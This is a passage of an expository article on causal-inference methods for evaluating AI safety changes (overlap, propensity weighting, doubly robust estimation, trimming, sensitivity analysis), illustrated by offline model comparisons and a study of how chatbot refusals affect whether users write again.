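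The gap may also be due to chance. In a second version of the example, each case in D has a 1% chance of being a control. The probability that all 15 are treated is then 0.99¹⁵, or 86%, so we should expect the empty cell. More data would fill it, but D would need about 3,000 cases to contain 30 controls.

The sample looks the same under both explanations, and Zivich and colleagues stress that only background knowledge can distinguish them. A developer can look up whether the safeguard covers every request in D, but an outside researcher with only the logs may have to guess.

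Some cases are borderline. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, so the probability of treatment isn't exactly zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation. Similarly, a model that refuses 999 of 1,000 extremism requests leaves one answered request to study. The model probably answered it because of something unusual about the request, such as its wording, so it is a poor guide to how the model would have answered the other 999.

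### Offline tests provide overlap by design

In an offline test, both versions of a model answer every prompt, so each prompt has a treated and a control response and positivity holds by design. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used this design at OpenAI to study a change in safety training. OpenAI had trained earlier models to comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent. The new method instead bases the reward on the response, multiplying its safety score by its helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers a safe alternative can get some.

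The researchers drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's real traffic. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a judge graded the responses.

| Category | Share of prompts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 67.1% | 6,040 |
| Hate | 13.7% | 1,230 |
| Sensitive information | 9.8% | 880 |
| Erotic content | 9.4% | 850 |

Even the smallest category has hundreds of prompts with responses from both models. The researchers divided each category by whether the user's intent was benign, malicious or unclear ("dual-use"). Most dual-use prompts concern illicit behaviour, so the dual-use results for the other three categories must be based on far fewer prompts.

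The study compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was meant to differ only in safety training. The new training made the model safer on dual-use illicit requests and malicious hateful ones, and slightly less safe on malicious illicit ones. The production pair was o3 and its successor GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. GPT-5 Thinking was safer in every category, and across categories it gained 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

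Both comparisons have complete overlap, but they estimate different quantities. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the controlled pair were equally safe, while GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3. Either other differences between the production models caused that improvement, or the new training works better in a stronger model, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. Human reviewers also rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour on a scale from 0 to 3, and found a gain of 0.06 for the controlled pair and 0.13 for the production pair. The production comparison shows which model is safer, but not how much of the difference is due to the training.

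An analyst can also lose the overlap after the test by averaging over only some of the responses. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those percentages may describe different prompts. If the newer model had stopped failing on the most dangerous prompts and behaved as before on the rest, its remaining failures would be milder on average even though none of them had changed. For their main set of prompts, Yuan and colleagues also calculated severity as a share of all responses, which avoids the problem.

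Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, restricted their comparison to deal with this problem. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page, and recorded whether the model opened the page and whether its answer was then harmful. Translating the requests from English into six other languages raised the average share of pages opened from 46.9% to 67.4%. A harm rate calculated only from cases where the model opened the page therefore covers a different set of requests in each language.

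Nawal and colleagues also compared only the requests for which the same model had opened the page in both languages. For the four closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, the harm rate on these matched requests was 19 to 39 points higher in each of the six languages than in English. Without matching, the average increase was only 14 points in the four languages with the least text on the web. This is probably because the unmatched data include requests for which the model opened the page only in translation, and these led to harmful answers less often. The matched comparison leaves out these extra requests, which are themselves a safety failure, so the researchers report the rate of opened pages separately.

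### Why logs are harder to compare

In real traffic, usually only one model answers each message, and the user, a router or the date determines which. Programmers, for example, may choose a particular coding assistant for their hardest projects, where any assistant would fail more often (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026, *The Partial Testimony of Logs*). A similar problem arises when the people who rate the answers also write the prompts (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers, so their ratings do not show how other users would rate technical answers.

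A safety team that compares the month before a model update with the month after cannot adjust for the date, because no date has both treated and control cases. If a terrorist attack in the second month changes what people ask about extremism, the comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of the update. Randomly assigning requests to the old and new models for a few weeks would solve this. Research that compares newer AI models with older ones has a similar problem. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) warn that these models differ in many ways at once, so a researcher may credit a new architecture with gains that came from better training data.

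Recording more features makes unmeasured confounding less likely but positivity harder to satisfy. Rudolph, Gimbrone and colleagues (2021) faced this conflict in *When effects cannot be estimated*, a study of US state laws that widen access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. When they used county and state features to predict whether a county had such a law by 2014, 33% of counties had a predicted probability below 1% or above 99%. Without the state features, only 0.1% did. But the state features included other overdose laws that states often passed at about the same time, so leaving them out would have mixed up the effects of the different laws. The researchers resolved this by making predictions for states instead of counties, since states pass the laws, and no state had such an extreme probability.

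The conflict is most severe in chat logs, because hardly any two long prompts are identical. If the full text of the prompt is the feature, almost every prompt has a response from only one model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a few underlying features, such as topic and tone, capture everything about the text that affects the outcome. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of those features. A broad label such as "extremism" makes overlap easy to find, but it may group a student's history question with a request for propaganda.

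### How a lopsided split reduces precision

A category can satisfy positivity and still have too few cases on one side. If N cases have the same variance σ² on both sides and a share e of them is treated, the variance of the estimated effect is

σ²(1/N₁ + 1/N₀) = σ²/(N × e(1 − e)),

as Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) show in *Moving the Goalposts*. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and both models fail 20% of the time, so σ² is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

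| Treated and control cases | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 900 and 100 | 4.2 points | 8 points |
| 990 and 10 | 12.7 points | 25 points |
| 1,000 and 0 | none exists | none exists |

The 990/10 split is no more precise than an even split of 40 cases. The interval in that row is also unreliable because ten control cases would contain about two failures.

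### Weighting cases by their propensity

The propensity e(x) is the probability that a case with features x is treated, and researchers can use it to make dissimilar groups comparable. For example, a router might send 90% of severe requests and 10% of mild ones to a new model, and the rest to the old model.

| Requests | New model's failures | Old model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mild | 1 of 50 (2%) | 18 of 450 (4%) |
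| 500 severe | 90 of 450 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 91 of 500 (18.2%) | 38 of 500 (7.6%) |

The new model fails half as often as the old one on each kind of request, yet more than twice as often overall, because it gets most of the severe ones. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by giving each treated case a weight of 1/e(x) and each control case a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)):

effect = (1/n) Σ [AᵢYᵢ/e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ/(1 − e(Xᵢ))].

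A mild request that went to the new model has a weight of 10, because it represents itself and nine others that went to the old one. The weighted failure rates are 11% for the new model and 22% for the old. This works like weighting a sample by the chance of selection, except that the analyst usually has to estimate the propensities from the data.

A developer may want to know how much the new model changed the failure rate on the requests it handled. This is the effect on treated cases. To estimate it, each treated case gets a weight of 1 and each control case a weight of e(x)/(1 − e(x)), which makes the controls resemble the treated cases. In the example, the old model's mild requests get a weight of 0.11 and its severe ones a weight of 9. The old model's weighted failure rate is then 36.4%, compared with 18.2% for the new model, so the new model halved the failure rate on the requests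 it received. This estimate needs only half of the positivity condition. Every kind of request that the new model received must be one that could also have gone to the old model, but a category that never received the new model does not affect the estimate.

The 50 severe requests now account for 90% of the weight on the control side. By Kish's approximation, the 500 control cases have an effective sample size of only about 62. A single case can do even more damage. If 100 cases have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is

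(100 + 50)² / (100 × 1² + 50²) = 22,500/2,600 = 8.7,

so the 101 cases are worth fewer than nine. If the heavy case is a failure, the estimated failure rate is at least 33%, whatever happened in the other 100. As Ma and Namkoong (2025) warn in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, the effective sample size can be tiny in a large dataset, and the usual intervals then tend to fail without any visible sign.

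However, a high effective sample size does not prove that the treated and control data overlap. If the router had sent every severe request to the new model, the remaining 450 controls would all be mild and have equal weights, so their effective sample size would be 450. The estimate would look precise but provide no information about severe requests. An analyst therefore has to count the treated and control cases in each category before calculating weights.

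### The doubly robust estimator

Instead of weighting, an analyst can predict what would have happened to the treated cases without treatment, using a model fitted to the control cases. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. For the effect on treated cases, it is

(1/n₁) Σ [Aᵢ − (1 − Aᵢ) × e(Xᵢ)/(1 − e(Xᵢ))] × [Yᵢ − m₀(Xᵢ)],

where n₁ is the number of treated cases and m₀(x) is the predicted failure rate of a control case with features x. For a treated case, the term is simply the outcome minus the prediction. The control cases then supply a correction, the weighted average error of the predictions, in the same way that a few human labels can correct a judge.

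The estimate approaches the true effect in large samples if either the predictions or the propensities are right. In the routing example, suppose the analyst ignores severity and predicts a 7.6% failure rate for every control case. The treated cases then fail 10.6 points more often than predicted. But the weighted controls fail 36.4% of the time, which is 28.8 points more than predicted. Subtracting this error from 10.6 gives the correct effect of −18.2 points. Now suppose the predictions are right (4% and 40%) but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity to 0.5. The treated cases fail 18.2 points less often than predicted, and the prediction errors among the controls average out to zero, so the estimate is again −18.2 points.

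Researchers have applied these tools to refusals in real chat logs, but the tools can't make up for an empty category. If the controls include no severe requests, there are no data for the correction to use, and the estimate relies on the statistical model's prediction. According to *A nonparametric super-efficient estimator of the average treatment effect* (2019), two common estimators of this kind can also be unstable when some cases have a very small estimated propensity.

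### Four ways to deal with poor overlap

When some cases have no good counterparts, an analyst can drop them, extrapolate, give bounds or change the question. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe the remedies as moving further from the original question to reach one that the data can answer. The table applies four responses to the example with categories A to D and ignores sampling error.

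| Response | Effect over all categories | Effect in category D |
|---|---|---|
| Drop D | −14.0 points (A to C only) | no figure |
| Extrapolate to D | −13.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Bound the effect in D | −16.4 to −10.3 points | −53.3 to +46.7 points |
| Ask only about removing the safeguard from A to C | −13.2 points | no figure |

The choice hardly affects the overall effect, because D has only 15 of the 246 cases, but the figure for D depends on it entirely. Poor overlap in a rare category may therefore do little harm to the overall average while leaving the category's own figure without any basis.

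Dropping cases with extreme propensities, known as trimming, can make an estimate more precise even though it uses less data. Suppose one category has 500 cases split evenly between two models, and another has 500 cases of which only 1% are controls. If the failure rate is 20% throughout, the average effect over both categories has a standard error of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the evenly split category alone. In *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) worked out which cases to drop for the greatest precision. They found that discarding every case with an estimated propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9 comes close to that precision for a wide range of data.

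Their earlier draft applied the method to a well-known dataset on a labour market programme, in which most of the comparison group had very different earnings histories from the participants. The method dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people and reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000. The choice of whom to drop did not depend on the outcomes, so the researchers could not use it to steer the result towards one they liked.

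After trimming, the estimate no longer describes the original population. The 312 people who remained were those for whom the data allowed a comparison, a group that no one had set out to study. Crump and colleagues argue that such a result is still useful for finding out whether a treatment harms at least some group. That is a good reason to trim when looking for damage done by a new safeguard, but finding none in the trimmed sample does not show that the safeguard is harmless elsewhere. If a router sends 95% of the severe requests, which matter most, to a new model, the 0.1 to 0.9 rule discards all of them.

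The figure of −3.6 points for D is an extrapolation that assumes the effects of its features add up. Each category in the original example is a combination of two yes-or-no features, and D differs from A in both. Without the safeguard, B fails 6.3 points more often than A, and C fails 8 points more often than A. If the effects add up, D would fail 50.3% of the time without the safeguard, compared with 46.7% with it. An analyst who assumed instead that the safeguard works as well in D as it does on average in the other categories would report −14 points, and the data are not enough to tell which assumption is better.

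Analysts who use more flexible software still have to choose. Zivich and colleagues estimated the propensities with a random forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data into small groups. When each group had to contain at least ten cases, the results resembled those of an ordinary regression. With a minimum of five, the forest could put D in a group of its own and estimate that its cases had no chance of being controls. The weights then could not be calculated, so there was no estimate.

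Shrinkage across categories is also extrapolation when a category has only treated or only control data. A category with no controls, for example, has no direct estimate of the effect, so its published figure would come entirely from the other categories. That figure may be a reasonable forecast, but a reader could mistake it for a measurement.

**Bounds.** The widest bounds need no assumption about D, since a failure rate must lie between 0% and 100%. They are of little use for the category itself. Ma and Namkoong narrow them by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. In their method, the expected outcome f under a given treatment can change only so fast as the features change:

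|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

The analyst calculates an ordinary interval for the part of the effect that comes from well-covered cases and a worst-case interval for the rest. If each is a 97.5% interval, adding the two lower endpoints and the two upper endpoints gives an interval for the whole effect with at least 95% coverage. The limit L is a guess, but the analyst can check how quickly outcomes change among the well-covered cases and can raise L until the conclusion no longer holds.

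The researchers tested this on data from a randomised trial of bonuses for unemployed people who found work. They knew the true effect from the trial, then sampled from the data so that the people with the largest and smallest predicted effects were almost never treated. As this group grew, intervals from the trimmed data missed the true effect more often. The test design was unfavourable to trimming, because trimming dropped the people whose effects differed most from the average. But a router that sends the riskiest conversations to a safer model would create the same pattern.

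Bounds give a range instead of a single number, and they are often much less precise. They also require a meaningful way to measure the distance between cases. Conversation length provides one, so the method could extend results from medium-length conversations to slightly longer ones. But there is no obvious distance between self-harm and extremism, so there is no good way to choose L for a whole category that lacks controls.

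Rudolph and colleagues could not estimate what would have happened if no state had ever passed a naloxone law, because every state had one by 2017 and no states were left to serve as controls for the last six. They instead asked what would have happened if each state had passed its law a year later, and found no sign of a positivity problem for that question in any year. They estimated that the delay would have led to 1.51 more opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2018 (95% interval −0.16 to 3.18). They presented this as a demonstration and warned against reading it as a causal effect, since they had probably missed some influences on overdose deaths and one state's law may affect its neighbours.

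A safety team could ask what would happen if a router's odds of intercepting each conversation fell by a tenth. Conversations that the router always intercepts would be unaffected, so the team would not need control data for them. The answer would help the team adjust the router, but it would not show how many failures the router prevents in total.

### What logs can add to an experiment

Developers have far more logged conversations than experimental ones, so it would be valuable if the logs could make up for a small experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis proved that, under certain conditions, an experiment and a simulator are enough to identify how well each model would do, and the logs are not needed. In the experiment, chance decides which model answers each request, and users score the answers. The simulator reruns any model on stored requests. The expected score of model a on request x is then

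q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the simulator's outputs m,

where r(x, m) is the average score that output m received for request x in the experiment. The simulator shows what each model would have written, and the experiment shows how people would have judged it. Since the users in the experiment did not choose their model, their tastes cannot bias the comparison.

The logs can make the estimate of r more precise, but they cannot make a biased comparison valid. The researchers tested several ways of using the logs on 48 news articles that 20 models had summarised. They simulated both the logs and the experiment from a fixed set of scored summaries. The table shows the regret, which is the gap between the recommended model's score and the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

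| Logged cases | Experimental cases | Regret, experiment only | Regret, best method using logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The logs helped when the experiment had 20 cases but not when it had 200, and even with 20 the benefit is uncertain. The experiment-only method ignores the logs, so its improvement from 0.0170 to 0.0140 must be chance variation between simulations. This variation is about as large as the gains from using logs. The last column is also biased towards the logs, because it shows whichever method did best in each row.

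With 20 experimental cases, a method that used only the biased logs still did better than the experiment alone. A small bias can cause less error than a lot of noise, which is also the argument for shrinkage. But an analyst needs unbiased data to tell whether the bias is small.

The doubly robust correction had mixed results for a similar reason. When Jin and Syrgkanis used it to estimate each model's average score, it reduced the typical error of predictions based on logs from 0.048 to 0.039. But it nearly doubled the error of predictions based on the experiment, from 0.084 to 0.161, because there were few experimental cases, which made the correction very noisy.

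A small experiment also contains few rare requests. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, randomly splitting 100,000 messages between two models would give each model about five relevant messages. Assigning more people in a crisis to the model that a developer believes is less safe would be hard to defend.

Replaying users' messages to the older model, without showing anyone the responses, avoids that problem. If trained graders then score the responses against a written policy, users' tastes do not affect the scores, so there is less need for an experiment. But the proof by Jin and Syrgkanis covers only single responses, so replay is less reliable for long conversations.

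## A study of refusals in chat logs and the comparisons it set aside

Real chat logs can have both too few control cases and poor overlap. In *RAW* (short for "refusal aversion in the wild"), Kireyev (2026) used such logs to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user writes again. The treated cases are conversations in which the model refused the user's first message, and the control cases are those in which it answered. Six of the 19 comparisons failed the study's tests of data quality, but Kireyev published their figures too, so readers can see what went wrong.

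The study's outcome is re-engagement, meaning that the user sends another message after the model's first response. This does not measure safety, since a model may lose a user by correctly refusing a dangerous request. Each of the 19 groups contains one model's conversations from one source of traffic, not one category of request, so the study has no figure for self-harm or extremism. But a comparison within one request category would face the same statistical problems.

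Nine groups come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the logs of a 2023 research demo where visitors could choose a model. Ten come from WildChat, the logs of a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models and whose users agreed to make their conversations public. Three of the WildChat groups are samples of general traffic, and the other seven are enriched with risky prompts. In every group, Kireyev analysed only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, because refusals are concentrated in those conversations.

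### How chance creates a comparison

Because responses are partly random, a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. Which user gets the refusal is then random, as it would be in an experiment. A real experiment would require a platform to answer risky requests on purpose, which is hard to justify.

Such reversals are fairly common. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts five times each on four small open models at temperature 1.0, the randomness setting that WildChat used. A judge labelled each response as refusing, partly helping or complying. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts.

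Exact repeats are too rare to support the whole analysis. In the group for Vicuna-13b, an open model, Kireyev found only 61 pairs of refused and answered prompts with similar content and nearly equal moderation scores, although the model had refused 537 times. The main estimate therefore uses every conversation and adjusts for the moderation score and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's content. Kireyev assumes that nothing else that influences refusal also affects whether the user writes again.

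Before the adjustment, users of Koala-13b, another open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. The adjustment reduced the gap to three points. Refusals were concentrated among risky prompts, whose senders were less likely to continue whether or not the model refused.

### One conversation, step by step

Kireyev works through the calculation for one conversation. A user asked GPT-4-Turbo for the synopsis of an invented *Encanto* episode in which one character hypnotises another to act like a dog. The model refused, and the user did not write again. The same request appears word for word in ten conversations in this group, and the model refused it in nine of them.

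The study uses the doubly robust estimator for the effect on treated cases. Each conversation contributes

[T − (1 − T) × e/(1 − e)] × (Y − m₀)/p,

where T is 1 for a refusal, Y is 1 if the user wrote again, e is the propensity, m₀ is the predicted chance that the user would write again after an answer, and p is the share of the group's conversations that the model refused, here 0.1632.

For the refused conversation, m₀ is 0.293. The contribution is

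(0 − 0.293)/0.1632 = −1.796.

The user had a predicted 29% chance of continuing after an answer but left after the refusal, so the conversation makes the estimated effect more negative.

In the one conversation where the model answered, the user did not write again either. Its propensity is 0.497 and its m₀ is 0.371, so it contributes

−(0.497/0.503) × (0 − 0.371)/0.1632 = +2.244.

This corrects the prediction, because the user was less likely to continue after an answer than the model of user behaviour predicted. That suggests the model also overstates how likely refused users would have been to continue. Kireyev used unrounded inputs, so the last digits differ from what these figures give. The average over all 36,410 conversations in the group is −0.134, an effect of −13.4 points.

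The paper's main text gives a different formula, which averages the effect over all conversations, refused or not. Under that formula, the refused conversation would contribute about −0.32. The appendix formula matches the one for treated cases in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), and Kireyev reproduced the published estimate by rerunning the pipeline in that appendix.

In this example, the model refused the request nine times out of ten, but the estimated propensities for the two conversations are only 0.559 and 0.497. They differ despite the identical text because the method splits the data into five parts and predicts each part using models trained on the other four. With a propensity of 0.9, the answered conversation would have a weight of nine instead of about one, and would contribute about +20. The estimate can still be accurate with wrong propensities if the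 predictions of user behaviour are right, but a single answered conversation is a poor check on those predictions.

### The groups that passed

Kireyev required each group in the main results to have at least 500 refused conversations, an effective sample size of at least 100 for those conversations, and a 95% interval no more than 12 points wide. Thirteen groups met all three requirements. The requirements do not depend on the size of the estimated effect, so they do not favour a particular result.

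| Group | Refused | Answered | Effect on re-engagement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LMSYS** | | | | |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | 1,226 | 3,814 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| Vicuna-13b | 537 | 1,670 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| Vicuna-33b | 600 | 7,154 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| Koala-13b | 898 | 1,533 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| **WildChat, general** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 540 | 5,282 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
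| GPT-4o-mini | 978 | 6,370 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| **WildChat, risky** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2,613 | 27,323 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1,952 | 13,014 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 766 | 18,465 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2,994 | 17,696 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 884 | 20,516 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | 5,943 | 30,467 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
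| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | 2,311 | 22,458 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |

In seven groups, a refusal significantly reduced re-engagement. For example, the study's figures imply that refusals by the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo cut re-engagement from about 28% to 14%. In the other six groups, the interval for the effect includes zero. Kireyev also repeated the analysis with a second judge's refusal labels, and the larger effects were more robust than the small ones.

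Differences between groups are much less certain than they may appear from the table. Kireyev points out that the effect of a refusal shrank over the three GPT-4 releases, from 17.4 points to 9.8. That 7.6-point difference has a standard error of about 6.1, so chance could easily explain it. GPT-4o appears to lose more users per refusal in general traffic than in risky traffic, but that difference is not statistically significant either, if the two samples are independent.

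### The groups that failed

| Group | Refused | Answered | Effective sample size, refused side | Width of interval (points) | Effect | Effect after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat, LMSYS | 1,608 | 757 | 698 | 23.2 | −24.5 | −18.0 |
| Claude-1, LMSYS | 375 | 384 | 79 | 56.6 | −25.1 | −12.6 |
| Claude-instant-1, LMSYS | 185 | 219 | 36 | 59.3 | +0.3 | −7.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, LMSYS | 196 | 383 | 45 | 37.3 | +3.9 | −11.1 |
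| GPT-4, LMSYS | 184 | 438 | 58 | 21.6 | −16.3 | −9.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, WildChat general | 178 | 9,666 | 152 | 6.3 | +0.7 | +4.0 |

The two Claude groups and the LMSYS groups for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 failed all three rules because they had too few conversations. Llama-2-13b-chat and GPT-4.1-mini each failed only one rule, for different reasons.

Llama-2-13b-chat had more refused conversations than most of the groups that passed, and 757 answered ones for comparison. Its interval was still 23.2 points wide, because most of the answered prompts were unlike the refused ones. With the same counts, the interval would have been at most 8.6 points wide if refusals had been unrelated to the prompt. The 2,365 conversations gave no more precision than about 285 would have if split evenly between comparable refusals and answers.

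Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and nearly half of all its prompts had an estimated propensity above 0.9. The few answered prompts in that range get very large weights. Kireyev capped propensities at 0.98, but a single answered conversation could still count as much as 49 refused ones.

The rule on effective sample size did not detect this because it applies to the refused side, and the large weights are on the answered side. An effective sample size for the answered side would have been more informative, but the study's standard diagnostics do not include one.

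Trimming the sample to propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed the estimate from −24.5 to −18.0. It also removed nearly half of the prompts, including those the model refused most consistently, so the two estimates describe different sets of requests. A comparison of closely matched prompts gave −14.5. All three estimates are negative, which suggests that refusals drove users away, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the analyst handles prompts that the model almost never answered.

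Kireyev writes that trimming moved the estimates for all six excluded groups towards zero, which would suggest that poor overlap had exaggerated them. The table shows this for only three groups. For the LMSYS version of GPT-3.5-turbo, trimming changed the estimate from +3.9 to −11.1.

In general traffic, GPT-4.1-mini refused only 178 of 9,844 risky prompts, or 1.8%. This fell short of the required 500 refusals, although the model's interval, 6.3 points wide, was narrower than those of several groups that passed. Kireyev chose 500 so that each part of the analysis would have at least 400 refused conversations for predicting how users behave after a refusal. The formula for treated cases does not use that prediction, so the stated reason does not apply to the published estimate. A minimum is still sensible, because the propensity model must be fitted on enough refusals to predict which prompts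 lead to them.

A narrow interval is also weak evidence of precision when an outcome is rare, because the standard error is then small in percentage points even with few cases. The width of the GPT-4.1-mini interval, 6.3 points, would fit a re-engagement rate of roughly 5% among refused users if most of the uncertainty came from their side of the comparison. An interval that wide is imprecise for such a low rate.

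The 12-point rule would be far too lenient for most safety failures. Suppose both models in a comparison fail 2% of the time and there are many control cases. By the usual formula, about 21 treated cases would be enough to make the interval narrower than 12 points, but a sample that size would usually contain no failures.

### Repeated users

The usual standard error treats every conversation as independent, but many conversations from one user provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The same is true of repeated answers to one prompt. A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding up each user's contributions and measuring how the totals vary between users. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), this method allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster, here one user's conversations, but assumes that different clusters are independent.

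The largest change was for GPT-3.5-turbo in risky traffic, the only group where refusals appeared to increase re-engagement substantially. The estimated increase was 8.2 points either way.

| Assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Conversations are independent | +6.0 to +10.3 |
| Similar prompts may be related | +0.3 to +16.0 |
| Conversations from the same user may be related | −5.9 to +22.2 |

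Accounting for the fact that some users had several conversations made the standard error 6.55 times as large, and the result was no longer significant. The variance rose by a factor of 43, so the group's 29,936 conversations gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

Many users in this group appear to have kept trying after a refusal. A judge classified 78% of their non-empty next messages as retries or attempts to escalate. Of all next messages after a refusal, 41% were empty. An empty message made the model generate a new response, which often contained what it had refused before. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3.

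The 12-point rule used the intervals that treat conversations as independent. With the clustered intervals, which account for repeated users, four of the 13 groups that passed would have failed: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini in risky traffic, the March 2023 GPT-4 and the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo. The largest effect in the main results, −17.4 points for GPT-4, has a clustered interval 21.8 points wide, almost as wide as the unclustered interval that excluded Llama-2-13b-chat.

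The estimates for the four LMSYS groups in the main results may also be less precise than they look. LMSYS-Chat-1M does not identify users, so Kireyev could adjust only for similar prompts, not for prompts from the same user. In the GPT-3.5-turbo example, adjusting only for similar prompts would have left the result significant.

Even the WildChat intervals rely on an imperfect way of identifying users. People could chat without an account, so Kireyev treated each scrambled internet address as one user. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that some users' addresses changed during a conversation. One person may therefore count as several independent users, which would tend to make the intervals too narrow.

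A few very active users create another problem. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that, in an earlier release of WildChat, 2% of the users who requested fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting one conversation per user reduced fiction's share of the log from 34% to 7.1%. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023) shows that the usual clustered standard errors can be wrong when some clusters (here, each user's conversations) are very large, however many conversations there are.

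Some of the "users" may also be computer programs. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found a surge of templated requests for tasks such as translation late in the WildChat data, and they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. Most or all of the data in Kireyev's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini groups comes from that period.

Automated traffic could explain the very precise estimate that refusals by GPT-4.1-mini lowered re-engagement by 0.2 points in risky traffic. The study's figures imply that only 1% to 2% of those users would have written again after an answer. A refusal could not have lowered re-engagement by more than that, so the result does not show that human users tolerate refusals from this model.

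Clustering also cannot correct for how the study defines its outcome. If a refused user starts a new conversation and pastes in the same prompt, the study counts the first conversation as abandoned. In the three largest groups of risky traffic, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from a single internet address, so people often sent the same or similar prompts in separate conversations. Some of the users counted as lost may therefore have retried in a new conversation.

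### Hidden confounders

The model's first response depends only on the prompt and the model's settings, which limits what could bias the comparison. But the embedding may miss something in the prompt, such as the style of a jailbreak, that affects both whether the model refuses and how persistent the user is. Users of the LMSYS site could also change the temperature, and the logs do not record their choices.

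Kireyev used a sensitivity analysis developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Its parameter Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which a hidden confounder could make the odds of treatment differ between two cases that look alike. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding. In *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Duan, Engelman and colleagues (2026) equate a Γ of 1.25 with a confounder that doubles both the odds of treatment and the odds of a higher outcome. By the same formula, a Γ of 3 is equivalent to a confounder that multiplies both by about 5.8.

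The calculation uses matched pairs, each with one refused and one answered conversation. It counts only the pairs in which one user wrote again and the other did not. If refusals had no effect and there were no hidden confounding, the refused user would be the one who left in about half of these pairs. A hidden confounder could raise that share to

Γ/(1 + Γ),

which is 75% when Γ is 3. The analyst increases Γ until confounding of that strength could explain the result at the 5% significance level.

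Suppose the refused user is the one who left in 70 of 100 such pairs. A Γ of about 1.6 would then be enough to make the result non-significant. With 700 of 1,000 pairs, Γ would have to be about 2.1. With 7 of 10, the result would not be significant even without a confounder. A low Γ may therefore mean only that there were few pairs, as Kireyev acknowledges, so the method will rarely give reassurance about a rare category.

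Six of the 13 main groups reached a Γ above 3, which Kireyev treats as strong evidence, but Γ applies to the matched comparison and not to the main estimate. For GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, a Γ of 4.94 supports a matched estimate of −13.1 points, while the main estimate is −1.0 and not significant. The matching used only the moderation score, so it could pair prompts about completely different subjects. In the Vicuna-13b group, it matched a request for code to destroy the world with a medical exam question. The matched comparison may therefore be robust to a hidden confounder and still be wrong because it ignores the subject of the prompts.

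The test also treats pairs as independent, even when many come from the same user. It doesn't detect poor overlap either. For example, Llama-2-13b-chat has a Γ of 3.43 even though its main estimate was too imprecise to include. Duan and colleagues add that hidden confounding can affect some subgroups more than others, so a high Γ for all of a model's traffic would not show that its result for self-harm requests is equally robust.

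### Why the strictest models can be the hardest to measure

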